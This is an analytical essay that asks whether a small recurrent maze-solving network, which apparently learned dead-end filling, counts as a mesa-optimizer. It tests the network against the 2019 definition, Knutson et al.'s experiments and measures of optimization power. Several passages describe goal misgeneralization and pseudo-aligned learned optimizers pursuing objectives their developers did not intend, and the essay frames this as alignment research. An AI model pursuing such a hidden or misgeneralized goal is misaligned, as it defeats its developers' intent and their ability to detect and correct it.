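# Whether a Narrow Learned Search Procedure Is a Mesa-Optimizer, and Why Its Range of Goals Matters

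## What a mesa-optimizer is, and why a maze solver is a test case

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs an optimization process. Programmers do not write a model's parameters by hand. They choose a measure of performance, such as how closely the model's answers match the right ones, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the score. This procedure is usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that helps. Training is therefore a search through possible models. The resulting model may only apply fixed rules of thumb, or it may search through possible answers or plans for a good one each time it receives an input. In the second case, the model is an optimizer as well as the training procedure that the programmers set up.

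Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They apply it to a whole neural network when the algorithm the network runs is an optimization algorithm. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*. A meta-optimizer sits one level above an optimizer and tunes it, and a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the training process that produced it. The *Mesa-Optimization* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI alignment, gives the 2019 paper as the primary reference but traces a similar idea to a 2003 mailing-list thread. It lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" as earlier names. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace "daemon" partly because the word suggests a little person inside the machine.

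### Two optimizers, two objectives

The *base optimizer* is the training process that selects a model's parameters, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select them, such as a loss or a reward. Only a model that is itself an optimizer has a *mesa-objective*, which is the criterion it uses to choose among its own possible outputs. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion the base optimizer found that gave good performance in training. Once training stops, the model's outputs depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

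Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, though they warn that the analogy doesn't hold up under close scrutiny. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out responses that selection has tuned. Humans make plans, mostly for things other than spreading their genes. A couple who decide not to have children may be pursuing their own aims very competently while doing badly on genetic fitness, the criterion that shaped their brains.

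### What makes a system an optimizer

All of this depends on what an optimizer is. For Hubinger and colleagues it is a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function, where that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The definition has four parts:

- There is an internal search. The system itself goes through candidates, as opposed to its designer or its training process having done so beforehand.
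- There is a search space, a set of candidates to go through. These may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar.
- There is an objective that scores the candidates, and the search looks for those that score well.
- The system represents that objective explicitly. The criterion has to be somewhere inside it, and not only in an observer's description of what it does.

Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through parameter settings and scores them with the loss. Planning algorithms fit too, since they search through possible plans for those that do well by some objective. Among neural networks, the paper's example is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built in a tree search over its internal representation of future states. The paper focuses on networks that learn to do something similar without anyone building it in.

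Later in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues concede that "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one because researchers can see so little of what happens inside neural networks. In a footnote, they say they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, which is what worries them, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

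The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not what the system achieves. The paper illustrates this with a bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it does not search through alternatives. The designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. Image classifiers are generally similar. Training has tuned them to make few errors, but that does not mean they run an optimization of their own when they label a picture.

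In 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, questioned Evan Hubinger's decision to define mesa-optimizers by their internal structure when training mostly rewards behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts a network to produce better outputs, Filan argued, so the outputs should be easier to predict than the structure. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but answered that two models can behave identically throughout training, one by searching for outputs that serve an objective and the other by applying a set of heuristics, and then behave quite differently on inputs that are new to both. Which of the two models training produces depends on the kind of internal structure it favours, for instance because that structure is simple. It is hard to say how simple an optimizer is, or how easily gradient descent would arrive at one, without first describing an optimizer's internal structure.

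A structural definition seems right, but it makes mesa-optimizers hard to identify, because good behaviour alone cannot establish that a network is one. Researchers have to examine the network's internals and work out what algorithm it runs, which they can do for very few networks, most of them small.

A system's *behavioral objective* is the one it appears to be optimizing. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning observes what a system does and infers a reward that would explain it. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick. The bottle cap's might be "1 for doing whatever the cap in fact does, 0 for anything else", which the cap always satisfies perfectly but which isn't useful to know. A mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective is likely to be more informative, because the mesa-objective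 guides its behaviour.

### Inner alignment and the red doors

A mesa-optimizer can differ from what its programmers wanted in two ways. The base objective may fail to capture their intended goal, and Hubinger and colleagues call closing that gap *outer alignment*. The mesa-objective may also differ from the base objective, and closing that gap is *inner alignment*. Even a flawless reward function does not guarantee a model that pursues what the function rewards.

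Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach something red" would therefore have earned exactly the same rewards. The difference shows only when someone moves the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and some of the other objects are red:

| Where the agent ends up | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
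|---|---|---|
| A red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door (new mazes) | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door (new mazes) | 0 | 1 |

In the paper's terms, an agent that goes to the blue door in each new maze is *robustly aligned*. An agent that goes to the red objects is *pseudo-aligned*, because its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective on the training data, with no guarantee that the two would agree elsewhere. The agent might also get lost. Hubinger often uses a variant, which he described on AXRP, where a green arrow marks the exit of every small training maze but appears somewhere in the middle of larger ones. A model that cannot solve the larger mazes has a capability problem. Hubinger is mainly concerned about a model that can solve them expertly but stops at the arrow, because it is still capable but no longer pursues the intended goal.

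This is now usually called *goal misgeneralization*, which means competently pursuing something other than the intended goal in new situations. Maze networks can show it. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) studied networks facing harder mazes than those in their training, and concluded that goal misgeneralization can occur in this kind of extrapolation.

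### The maze network

In 2019 mesa-optimizers were mostly a theoretical possibility. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples, because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems and thought that producing one in an existing system would probably require an artificial set-up.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a maze as one example of a task that might favour mesa-optimization. If a model has to output a path through a long and complicated maze, a list of every turn is a long description, while a general procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. A base optimizer that favours short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general procedure, even if training contained only one maze. The same argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. On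 this argument, a maze is a natural place to look for a small mesa-optimizer, and a researcher can also check the answer by eye.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, then a scientist at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wanted such examples. He explained on AXRP (2025) that his larger aim was to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to detect a network's goals and whether it is hiding its intentions from developers or users. He planned to begin with toy models that show goal-directed behaviour, learn how they represent their goals and act on them, and work up to large language models. At the start, he expected a planning network to consider several possible futures, score each by some internal criterion, and act on the best. By the time of the interview he had come to doubt that planning must work this way, but his original picture is very close to the 2019 definition,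 with possible futures as the search space and an internal criterion for scoring them.

In February 2023, Garriga-Alonso trained a small network on mazes and plotted how its output changed as it computed. He interpreted the plots as showing that the network had learned *dead-end filling*, a method that closes off a maze's dead ends until only the route between two marked points is left. He described the result in the AXRP interview, released in January 2025, but his written account was still a draft. It was not on his list of forum posts on 3 May 2025, so he published it after that date, more than two years after the work.

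In the post, he called the network "technically a learned optimizer", meaning a mesa-optimizer, because its algorithm can connect any two points. But he judged it "not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers" because the range of goals it can optimize for is very limited.

In his AXRP interview, he had put the complaint a little differently, saying that the algorithm "could be said to be planning but does not generalize very much". He said it works only for this specific problem, which is so small that the network has an activation for every location in the maze and can represent all the possible states at once. These complaints concern the kind of problem and its size. It is not obvious whether they amount to a complaint about a limited range of goals, and the post does not define a range of goals.

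He had by then moved on to networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a July 2024 post he published with collaborators, calls one of those networks a mesa-optimizer, without the qualifier "technically". It also offers the network to other researchers as a *model organism*, a small system in which they can study a property they expect to find in larger ones. The maze network was also called a mesa-optimizer, but it was not recommended as a model organism.

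The verdict on the maze network runs together three questions that could have different answers.

Garriga-Alonso thought the network was "technically" an optimizer, and the qualifier suggests he did not expect much to follow from that. He did not check the network against each part of the 2019 definition, and it is not clear in advance that a procedure for filling in dead ends searches through candidates or scores them against anything.

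The definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't appear to require a range of goals, since it refers to "some objective function" and one would seem to be enough. Garriga-Alonso mentions the network's narrowness only after granting it the label, as a reason not to care very much about the label. But he grants it because the network can connect *any* two points, which is already a claim about range. His two sentences don't settle whether he would also apply the label to a network that could connect only one fixed pair of points.

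Garriga-Alonso says plainly that the range of goals affects how useful the network is for study. The 2019 paper gives him some support, because Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world" as a particular concern, and a maze solver is nothing like that. But their remark is about danger, and a harmless system can still be worth examining, depending on what one hopes to learn. A network that handles one task may be enough to show whether gradient descent can build a search procedure at all, but it may be of very little help to someone who hopes to recognise a hidden long-term goal inside a large language model, which was closer to Garriga-Alonso's aim.

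## How the maze-solving network finds a path

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the network that Garriga-Alonso later trained on mazes. Bansal and colleagues wanted a network that could learn from small puzzles and then solve much larger ones by computing for longer. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) had pursued the same idea, but networks of that design, when trained on 9×9 mazes, could only solve mazes up to about 13×13. Their output deteriorated if they ran for many more steps, which Bansal and colleagues call "overthinking".

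The input is a colour picture of a maze, with black walls, white passages, a green square for the start and a red square for the end. The correct output is a picture of the same size in which the path from start to end is white and everything else is black. The network trains only on mazes and their finished solutions, without being shown how to find the path. The loss measures, pixel by pixel, how well the network separates the path from everything else.

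A maze's stated size counts both its cells and the positions between them, which hold either walls or openings, so a 9×9 maze has 25 cells, not 81. Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, explains that the picture uses 2×2 pixels for each position and adds a three-pixel border, so a 9×9 maze is 24 pixels wide. By the same arithmetic, the 33×33 maze on which Garriga-Alonso tested his network has 289 cells and fills a 72×72 image.

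The training set contains 50,000 mazes, each 9×9, according to Knutson and colleagues. The program that made them opened passages at random until it had reached every cell, and it never closed a loop. Each maze is therefore an acyclic graph, or tree, with exactly one non-repeating path between any two cells. Garriga-Alonso pointed out that this makes the task very simple. The network doesn't have to search for the shortest path, because there is only one path to find.

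### One block, applied again and again

The network has three parts. A first layer, *p*, turns the image *x* into 128 feature maps, which are grids of numbers the same size as the image. A block of four convolutional layers, *r*, updates these grids, and the network applies this block repeatedly with the same parameters each time. Three final layers, *h*, turn the grids into a score for each pixel. If φ stands for the feature maps, *m* steps of computation look like this:

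- φ₀ = p(x)
- φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x), for k = 1, 2, …, m
- output = h(φₘ)

Bansal and colleagues call the *x* in the second line *recall*. At every step the network receives the original image again alongside its own features, so it always has access to the maze. None of the networks they trained without recall could solve 59×59 mazes.

A convolutional layer computes each new value from a small patch of old ones. The same layers can therefore work on a picture of any size, so a network trained on 9×9 mazes can run on much larger ones without changes. The small patches also mean that information can cross only a few pixels per step. The network therefore has to use a local method, in which each cell responds to what is next to it, and it must take many steps to find a long path.

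Training uses at most 30 steps. If the loss scored only the output at step 30, the network might learn a routine that finishes exactly then and does something useless at step 31. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a second term, the *progressive loss*. They run the block for a random number of steps *n*, treat the resulting features as if the computation were just beginning, run it for a random number *k* of further steps, and score the output. Only the last *k* steps contribute to the gradient, so training rewards the network for improving on a partial solution, however many steps have already gone by. The full loss is

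L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive

where L_full scores the output after all 30 steps. In their best maze networks α was only 0.01, but even this small weight made a difference. Networks with recall averaged 97% accuracy on 59×59 mazes when their training included the progressive loss and 83% when it did not. Bansal and colleagues also tried 100 mazes of size 201×201, for which the network needed about 2,000 steps. It solved 74 of them, and in 20 of the 26 failures it got a single pixel wrong.

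This kind of training puts some pressure on the network to solve mazes in few steps, since it must have a workable answer whenever someone stops it. Garriga-Alonso inferred that the network would settle on an algorithm that takes as few steps as possible, but the pressure is weaker than that inference suggests. With Bansal and colleagues' settings, the progressive term makes up a hundredth of the loss and scores the output after about 23 of the 30 steps on average. They also tried penalizing long computations directly. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 mazes, so pushing harder for speed does not necessarily produce a method that scales.

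### Dead-end filling

The method Garriga-Alonso believes the network learned is one that a person can carry out with a pencil:

1. Mark the start and the end.
2. Find every open cell, other than the two marked ones, that has at most one open neighbour. These are the dead ends.
3. Fill them in, so that they count as wall from now on.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when there are no dead ends left. The cells still open are the answer.

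Filling one dead end often creates another, so a blind corridor shrinks back cell by cell until it reaches a junction.

On a tree, this procedure always leaves exactly the path. Each cell between the start and the end has two neighbours on the path, so it cannot become a dead end until the procedure removes one of them. No path cell can therefore be the first removed, so the whole path survives.

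Removing a dead end from a tree leaves a smaller tree, and a tree with two or more cells always has at least two dead ends. When the procedure stops, only the marked start and end cells can still be dead ends, so the remaining tree has exactly two. A tree with exactly two dead ends is a single unbranched line, so this one must be the path from start to end.

The example maze has eight cells. A to E form a connected row in alphabetical order, F connects only to B, and a side branch runs from C through G to H. In the last column of the table, the maze also has a passage from B to D.

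| | Joining A and E | Joining F and H | Joining A and E, with B–D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round fills | F, H | A, E | F, H |
| Second round fills | G | D | G |
| Still open at the end | A–B–C–D–E | F–B–C–G–H | A, B, C, D and E, including the loop B–C–D |

Only the marks change between the first two columns. The same rules join any pair of cells, which is why Garriga-Alonso called the network a learned optimizer. Whether the rules could also join three or more cells is a question about the network's range of goals.

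The extra passage breaks the procedure. The shortest route from A to E is now A–B–D–E, and C is an unnecessary detour. But C opens onto both B and D, so it is not a dead end, and neither is anything else that remains. The procedure stops with the loop still in its answer. Joining F and H goes wrong in the same way. The right path is still F–B–C–G–H, but D survives as well, because after E has gone it still opens onto B and C. (On a square grid a loop needs at least four cells, so one should read these passages as corridors of whatever length is needed.)

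The first half of the proof still holds in a maze with loops, so every cell on a route from start to end survives. The second half fails, because such a maze can run out of dead ends before it has shrunk to a line.

### Garriga-Alonso's two kinds of paint

Garriga-Alonso worked out his description before he knew the method had a name, and later found it in Wikipedia's article on maze-solving algorithms. His version colours cells instead of removing them. The start and end begin with positive paint and the dead ends with negative paint, and both kinds spread along the corridors. At a junction, the paint stops until all but one of the branches have some. If all of that paint is negative, the junction turns negative and the paint spreads down the remaining branch. If any of it is positive, the junction turns positive.

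With A and E as the ends, F and H start out negative. In the first round, negative paint spreads from H to G, and positive paint spreads from A to B and from E to D. C now has two positive neighbours and one negative, so it turns positive. The positive cells are A, B, C, D and E, the same answer as before.

His evidence is the plot of the network's successive outputs over 40 steps on a single 33×33 maze, much larger than those in training. Bright pixels are those the network currently puts on the path, and dark pixels are those it rules out. He presented the algorithm as "roughly" what he thought the network was doing. He did not report changing the network's internal state to see whether the output then changed as the algorithm would predict.

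A plot like this can still rule out some methods, because dead-end filling is not the only local way to solve a maze. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a similar repeating network by hand so that it carries out breadth-first search. Activation floods outward from the start and the end at the same time, and each cell counts how long ago the flood reached it. Once the floods meet, the network uses the counts to trace the shortest path back. When Earle and colleagues trained a network instead of setting its weights by hand, it first activated every open cell and then gradually pruned those not between the start and the end. If Garriga-Alonso is right that negative paint spreads inward from the dead ends, his network is not just flooding outward from the start.

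*NeuralSolver* (2024) reports something similar in a recurrent network with a different design. Its plots show which parts of the network's internal state are still changing at each step. Again judging by eye, the changes appear to start at the dead ends and move towards the route between the player and the goal.

Bansal and colleagues interfered with running networks to study their stability, not to look for a particular algorithm. In one test they let a network solve a maze, then moved the end two squares closer to the start. The network corrected its answer within very few steps. Dead-end filling would also adjust quickly. If the end moves from E to C in the eight-cell example, E and D become a dead end, which two rounds of filling remove.

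Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with dead-end filling. They ran a network on one maze for 50 steps, then replaced its features with those from a different maze while leaving the input image unchanged. Networks with recall recovered and solved the maze in the image. But dead-end filling only closes cells, so if the imported features treat a cell on the correct path as filled, the algorithm cannot reopen it. The network, then, can apparently undo its own filling.

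### How closely the network matches the algorithm

Knutson and colleagues tested this idea on a much larger scale. They used the network trained by Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, rather than Garriga-Alonso's own copy. Their results therefore apply to his copy only if two training runs of the same design learned much the same thing. They ran DT-Net and their own dead-end filling program on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops. The two agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including the ones that dead-end filling gets wrong.

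The best evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling is that the two make the same errors on mazes with loops. Every correct method gives the same output on a maze without loops, so agreement there cannot distinguish dead-end filling from breadth-first search. On a maze with loops, breadth-first search would find a shortest path, while dead-end filling would leave the loops in, as DT-Net did. Knutson and colleagues also tested a second network, PI-Net, which had low agreement with dead-end filling, but mostly because its outputs looked like the algorithm's with some stretches missing.

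A network can produce the same final outputs as an algorithm without running it, which is why Knutson and colleagues use the word "emulate." A stronger test would check whether the network's intermediate states match the algorithm's, step by step. According to Knutson and colleagues, a 2023 manuscript by Schwarzschild and others, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, provides some evidence that DT-Net also matches dead-end filling in this stronger sense. Garriga-Alonso's plot provides the same kind of evidence for one maze.

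DT-Net reliably solves larger mazes of the kind it saw in training. Knutson and colleagues tested it on 100 mazes at each size from 9×9 up to 99×99 (2,500 cells), counting an answer as correct only if it was a valid path of minimal length. Given 3,000 steps, it solved every maze. On most mazes, its features ended up alternating between two states indefinitely, whereas dead-end filling stops changing once there is nothing left to fill. This alternation did not affect accuracy.

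The match with dead-end filling breaks down after a seemingly minor change to where the maze starts. Knutson and colleagues report that in every training maze the start was itself a dead end, with one open neighbour. When they let the start fall anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net, but only to 0.94 for PI-Net. Accuracy fell as the number of openings around the start increased, but the failure rate stayed about the same on larger mazes. Some wrong answers were off by one or two pixels, others lacked large pieces of the path, and mistakes were often on the start cell or right next to it.

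The drop in accuracy is much easier to understand if no training maze had an open start. Schwarzschild describes the start and end as "chosen at random", which may seem to conflict with this account of the training data, but he might only mean at random among the permitted cells.

Ordinary dead-end filling solves such mazes. The start is marked, so the procedure never fills it, and the proof above does not require the start to be a dead end.

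Garriga-Alonso's paint version can apparently fail when the start is not a dead end, though this is an inference from his wording that neither he nor Knutson and colleagues tested. If the start in the eight-cell example is at D, which opens onto both C and E, and the end is at E, ordinary filling removes A, F and H, then B and G, then C, and leaves D–E. In the paint version, B and G correctly turn negative, but C then has two negative neighbours and one positive one, the start, so the rule for junctions turns it positive. Paint therefore spreads from the start into a branch that leads nowhere. This cannot happen when the start is a dead end, because its only opening leads towards the end.

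So the two versions do give different answers when the start has two open neighbours, at least if one takes his rules literally. A small change would make the paint version give the same answers as ordinary filling. An unmarked cell would turn negative whenever all but one of its neighbours are negative, even if it had already turned positive.

DT-Net's behaviour fits neither ordinary filling nor the literal paint rules very well. Ordinary filling would solve every maze with an open start, but DT-Net fails on more than a quarter of the mazes when the start can be anywhere. The literal paint rules would fail whenever a blind branch of any length leaves the start, yet DT-Net solves many such mazes. The paint rules also treat the start and the end alike, and nobody reports that the end had to be a dead end in training. If it did not, the literal rules would have failed on ordinary training mazes,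 which DT-Net solves perfectly. More likely, the network learned something close to ordinary filling but never had to learn what to do around a green square with several openings. This is why Knutson and colleagues say only that it has *approximately* learned the algorithm. In their summary for a January 2026 talk, they write only that at least one network "may have learned" it.

### Loops, and what the network was aiming at

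Knutson and colleagues add loops by opening each remaining wall with some probability, which they call *percolation*. DT-Net's accuracy collapses as percolation rises above zero, and running it for more than 30 steps doesn't help. Extra steps greatly improve accuracy on large acyclic mazes because the network has not finished, but on mazes with loops it has apparently already finished with a wrong answer.

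The obvious remedy is to put loops in the training data, but the results are mixed. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different amounts of percolation. Raising percolation from 0 to 0.01 produced a surprisingly large jump in overall accuracy, although only about 15% of the training mazes would contain a loop at that level. Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, took the jump to indicate that the network had switched to a different algorithm. The later paper calls this only a possibility, since nobody could identify the new algorithm. A network trained without loops had a recognizable method that scaled well on trees. Networks trained with loops were more accurate overall but worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs were less consistent and did not clearly match any method.

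Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the original failures. In the training mazes, "find the shortest path" and "remove everything that leads to a dead end" always give the same picture, so the training data fit both equally well, as with the red doors. In mazes with loops, the pictures differ, and DT-Net competently removes the dead ends instead of finding the shortest path. The researchers wonder whether networks like this learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

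This seems a reasonable description of the failures on loops, where the wrong answers are almost exactly the ones that dead-end filling would give. It does not fit the failures with open starts, which look more like a loss of capability. They have no discernible pattern, and nobody has proposed a different goal that the network would achieve by leaving out pieces of the path. Even the failures on loops could be described without mentioning goals, by saying that the network learned a procedure that is valid only on trees. Saying that it pursued the wrong goal assumes that it had a goal, and whether it did depends partly on whether removing dead ends is a kind of search.

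## Testing the maze network against the 2019 definition

Under the 2019 definition, the maze network is a mesa-optimizer if training produced a procedure that searches through candidates for those that score high on an objective, and the network represents that objective explicitly. Dead-end filling is simple enough to compare with each part of the definition.

Any result for dead-end filling applies to DT-Net only so far as the network really runs that algorithm. Knutson and colleagues compared only the outputs of the two, and they are unsure whether any of the existing networks they tested has learned an algorithm, meaning one that is correct, interpretable and scales to harder problems. So even if dead-end filling is a search, DT-Net might reach the same answers in some other way. DT-Net might also be doing something extra that counts as a search, even if dead-end filling doesn't.

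### Was the procedure learned?

This is the easiest condition for the network to meet. Bansal and colleagues designed one block of layers to run repeatedly, with the maze as input each time, but gradient descent determined what the block would do to the maze.

Programmers can also write a search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues mention the best programs for chess and Go, in which the tree search is hard-coded and training supplies only the heuristics that guide it. The maze network whose weights Earle and colleagues set by hand is similar. It may well be an optimizer, if breadth-first search counts as optimization, but it can't be a mesa-optimizer because no base optimizer found it.

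The maze network's design allowed it to learn only a repeated local update, but this doesn't disqualify it as a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' account. They treat such design choices as making mesa-optimizers more or less likely. They expect recurrent networks to be good candidates because these can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, and they expect shared weights to favour compact procedures.

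Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure to finish quickly to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because it favours rules of thumb prepared during training, which leave less to work out when the network runs. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, Garriga-Alonso called the maze network a learned optimizer, but he also argued that training pushed it towards the algorithm with the fewest steps. If so, Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis implies that this pressure made the network less likely to become a mesa-optimizer. The pressure was probably weak, so this may not matter much.

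A model can also learn its answers without learning a procedure. The 2019 paper's example is a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input separately and so will never be a mesa-optimizer. The maze network is clearly not tabular. Training used 50,000 mazes, but there are 557,568,000 ways to join the 25 cells of a 5×5 grid into a tree. The network also solves mazes with a hundred times as many cells.

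### What would it be searching through?

Paths are the obvious candidates for the search. Because the maze is a tree, only one non-repeating path joins the start to the end, so a search limited to such paths would have only one candidate. A less trivial search space contains every non-repeating path that begins at the start, wherever it ends. With 25 cells, there are 24 of these, one to each other cell.

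The output format suggests a different search space. The network labels each pixel as on or off the route, so its possible outputs correspond to sets of cells. There are 2²⁵ such sets, about 33.6 million, and nearly all of them are scattered cells that don't form a path.

One could also count partial fillings as the candidates. These are the sets of cells that the procedure can pass through on its way to the answer. On a tree, each is a connected piece of the maze that contains both marks. When the procedure joins A and E in the eight-cell maze, it goes from all eight cells to six and then to five.

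The definition allows any of these spaces, but the choice matters because dead-end filling resembles a search much more in some than in others.

### Optimization power in bits

Hubinger and colleagues borrow a measure of how much optimizing a system does, and one might hope that it would show which space is the right one. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, who described it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

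optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight outcomes. Achieving the second-best takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, so Hubinger and colleagues describe the measure as the number of times an optimizer can divide its search space in half.

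For the maze network, the result depends almost entirely on the space:

| Possible outcomes | 25 cells | 2,500 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Paths between the two marked points | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Paths from the given start | 4.6 bits | 11.3 bits |
| Sets of cells | 25 bits | 2,500 bits |

The network does the same thing in every row, but making the maze a hundred times larger multiplies the network's optimization power by about two and a half on one count and by a hundred on another. One could also count possible output images instead of cells. The output for a 25-cell maze has 24×24 pixels, each black or white, which gives 576 bits.

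Critics noticed the general problem early. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else. People often explain the measure by saying that a one-in-a-million solution, worth 19.9 bits, would take a million random tries to match. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what counts as a random try. In a maze, it could mean drawing a random path or drawing a random set of cells, which are very different.

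*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers replacing the counting with a default probability distribution for what would happen if the optimizer did nothing. Two bits then means that the default chance of doing this well was a quarter. One commenter objected that finding the right default is the entire problem, and the maze network seems to illustrate this. An untrained network would presumably output some meaningless pattern, which is a reason to count pictures but doesn't require us to.

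This uncertainty carries over to an argument in the 2019 paper about when training should produce mesa-optimizers. Suppose that training can supply *P* bits of optimization, and that the model will face *N* situations that each need a different policy. Let *x* be the bits the model supplies itself whenever it runs, and *f(x)* what training must spend to find a model capable of that. The optimization available in each situation is then

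(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all *N* situations, whereas the model can apply all of *x* to the one in front of it. The larger *N* is, the greater the advantage of leaving the work to the model. *N* is enormous for mazes, so the argument favours a network that works out each maze as it comes. That seems right, and it holds however one counts, provided one counts *P* and *x* in the same way. But it doesn't show whether the network supplies its *x* bits by searching.

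The measure doesn't depend on how the answer was found. A lookup table containing the right answer would score as many bits as the maze network. The commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who raised the problem of the default also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns vastly more optimization power to pressing the first. Similarly, a sorting routine that puts 25 different items in order picks one of 25! possible arrangements, which scores about 84 bits. That is far more than the maze network scores, whether we count cells or paths, but few people would conclude that sorting involves more searching.

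### Elimination as a kind of search

Gradient descent is the best precedent for calling dead-end filling a search. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer, although it keeps only one setting of the parameters, computes which direction is downhill, and moves that way, rather than comparing many candidates. Dead-end filling also keeps one candidate, a partly filled maze, and repeatedly replaces it with a smaller one. When the maze is a tree, every replacement keeps the two marks connected, so the procedure ends with the smallest connected set that contains both marks, which is the route.

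Filling also narrows down the paths. The eight-cell maze has seven paths from A, one to each other cell. Each filled cell eliminates only the path that ends there. Filling F and H in the first round rules out A–B–F and A–B–C–G–H, and filling G then rules out A–B–C–G. Only the route to E and the shorter paths along it remain. If search means reducing a space of possibilities to the ones that fit, this looks like a search. It also matches the description of optimization power as repeated halving, since deciding whether a cell is in or out halves the number of possible sets of cells.

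However, the procedure never represents any of those paths as a path. After the first round, F counts as wall, but nothing in the procedure's state corresponds to having considered A–B–F and rejected it. Each filling is also final. A blind corridor cannot be on the way from A to E, so the procedure can close it without comparing it with anything else or revising the decision later.

In a comment on *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a post about training transformers (the kind of network behind large language models) on mazes, its team wrote that search "requires iterative reasoning with subgoal evaluation". Dead-end filling is iterative, but closing a corridor does not evaluate a subgoal. The post lists discarding dead ends as one hypothesis about how maze models work. Another is that the model looks for bottlenecks, positions that a route has to pass through, which would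 be much closer to reasoning about subgoals.

Sorting is a problem for the generous view. A simple routine goes along a list and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Every swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by one, and the routine ends at the single correct arrangement. One can describe this as a descent through the space of arrangements, with the number of out-of-order pairs as the score, but the routine never calculates that number, and the description adds nothing to the instruction to swap neighbours. The same appears to be true of dead-end filling.

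What separates gradient descent from sorting, then? Gradient descent uses information about how the loss changes around its present candidate, and the loss is a measure of the whole candidate. The sorting routine looks only at two items. Whether a system consults some evaluation of its candidates seems a better place to draw the line than whether it makes steady progress:

| Procedure | What it holds as it runs | What it checks | Is it search? |
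|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Stored answers | Whether the input matches an entry | No |
| Sorting routine | One arrangement, which it repairs | Whether two neighbours are in order | Only if steady progress is enough |
| Dead-end filling | One set of cells, which it reduces | Whether an unmarked cell has at most one open neighbour | Only if steady progress is enough |
| Breadth-first search | Many partial routes at once | Whether any of them has reached the end | Yes |
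| Planner | Several complete plans | How well each one does | Yes |

Breadth-first search is an awkward case for the strict view because it doesn't score finished routes either. It explores in order of distance, so the first route to reach the goal is a shortest one. But it does extend alternative routes and test them against the goal. In the version that Earle and colleagues built, the count in each cell records how the flood got there, so one can read the partial routes from the network's state. Dead-end filling neither extends alternative routes nor tests them against the goal. It seems closer to sorting than to breadth-first search, though the difference is one of degree.

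### When there is only one path to find

Mazes without loops may also be too easy to require search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, raise this doubt about earlier proofs that networks can learn to find paths. Most of those proofs concern trees, where at most one path joins two points and "the need for genuine search is largely absent". In an appendix, they call trees "search-trivial" because neither branching nor backtracking arises.

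Their own subject is depth-first search on directed graphs, which are points joined by one-way links. Depth-first search moves from its current point to a neighbour it hasn't visited. If there is none, it backtracks to the previous point and tries another branch. It ends when it reaches the target or has visited every point it can reach. Since directed graphs can contain loops as well as dead ends, the search has to keep a record of where it has been.

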